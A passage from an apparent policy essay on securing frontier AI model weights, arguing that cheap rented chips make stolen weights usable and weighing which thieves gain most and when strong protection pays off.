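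The comparison fails for running a model. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 20 of them cost about $1,440 a day, and the order looks like any small software company's. Many attacks would take less than a day. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network attack would cost, at list prices, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

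Scarce chips would still limit a government that wanted to use a stolen model across its whole economy or for large-scale AI research, but they wouldn't stop a gang that only needed to run one copy for a weekend.

This weakness in the chip argument makes weight security more important. Making a frontier model today may take 160,000 chips and a staff of experts, but someone who has the weights may need only 20 rented chips to run it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to secure both chips and weights, since chip controls can stop people from making a model but not from running a stolen one.

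### When protecting weights is still worthwhile

The benefit differs from thief to thief, because some have much better alternatives than others:

| Thief | What it can get without theft | What stolen weights would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal gang | The best open-weight model | A lead of some months, plus abilities that closed services refuse to provide |
| Government with few chips | The best open-weight model, and perhaps modest training of its own | A frontier model that it could run but not build |
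| Government with leading AI developers | A model slightly behind the frontier | Immediate use of the best model, and clues to how it works |

A thief gains much only if the stolen model is clearly better at something dangerous than the models available to download. A model that can find serious software flaws that every open-weight model misses therefore needs far more than ordinary commercial security, even if its average score is only slightly higher than theirs. Ordinary commercial security is enough for a model whose only advantage is writing better poetry.

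The value of the heavier protection also depends on what other companies do. If a competitor plans to publish an equally capable model next month, a thief loses only a month by waiting. If the competitor keeps its model private but guards it badly, the thief can steal that one instead. Common rules for all developers of comparable models would therefore achieve more than excellent security at one. These developers would also have to watch for distillation and keep their methods reasonably private. Otherwise, others could come closer to matching their models without theft, and the weights would be less worth guarding.

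Protecting a model's weights gives defenders time, but someone has to use it. A company that finds its unreleased model can break into common hospital software could give the software's makers early access to the model and keep the weights under its strongest protection until hospitals have installed the fixes. Once testers find that a downloadable model matches the company's model in every dangerous ability, the company can move the old weights to cheaper storage and use its strongest protection for the next model.
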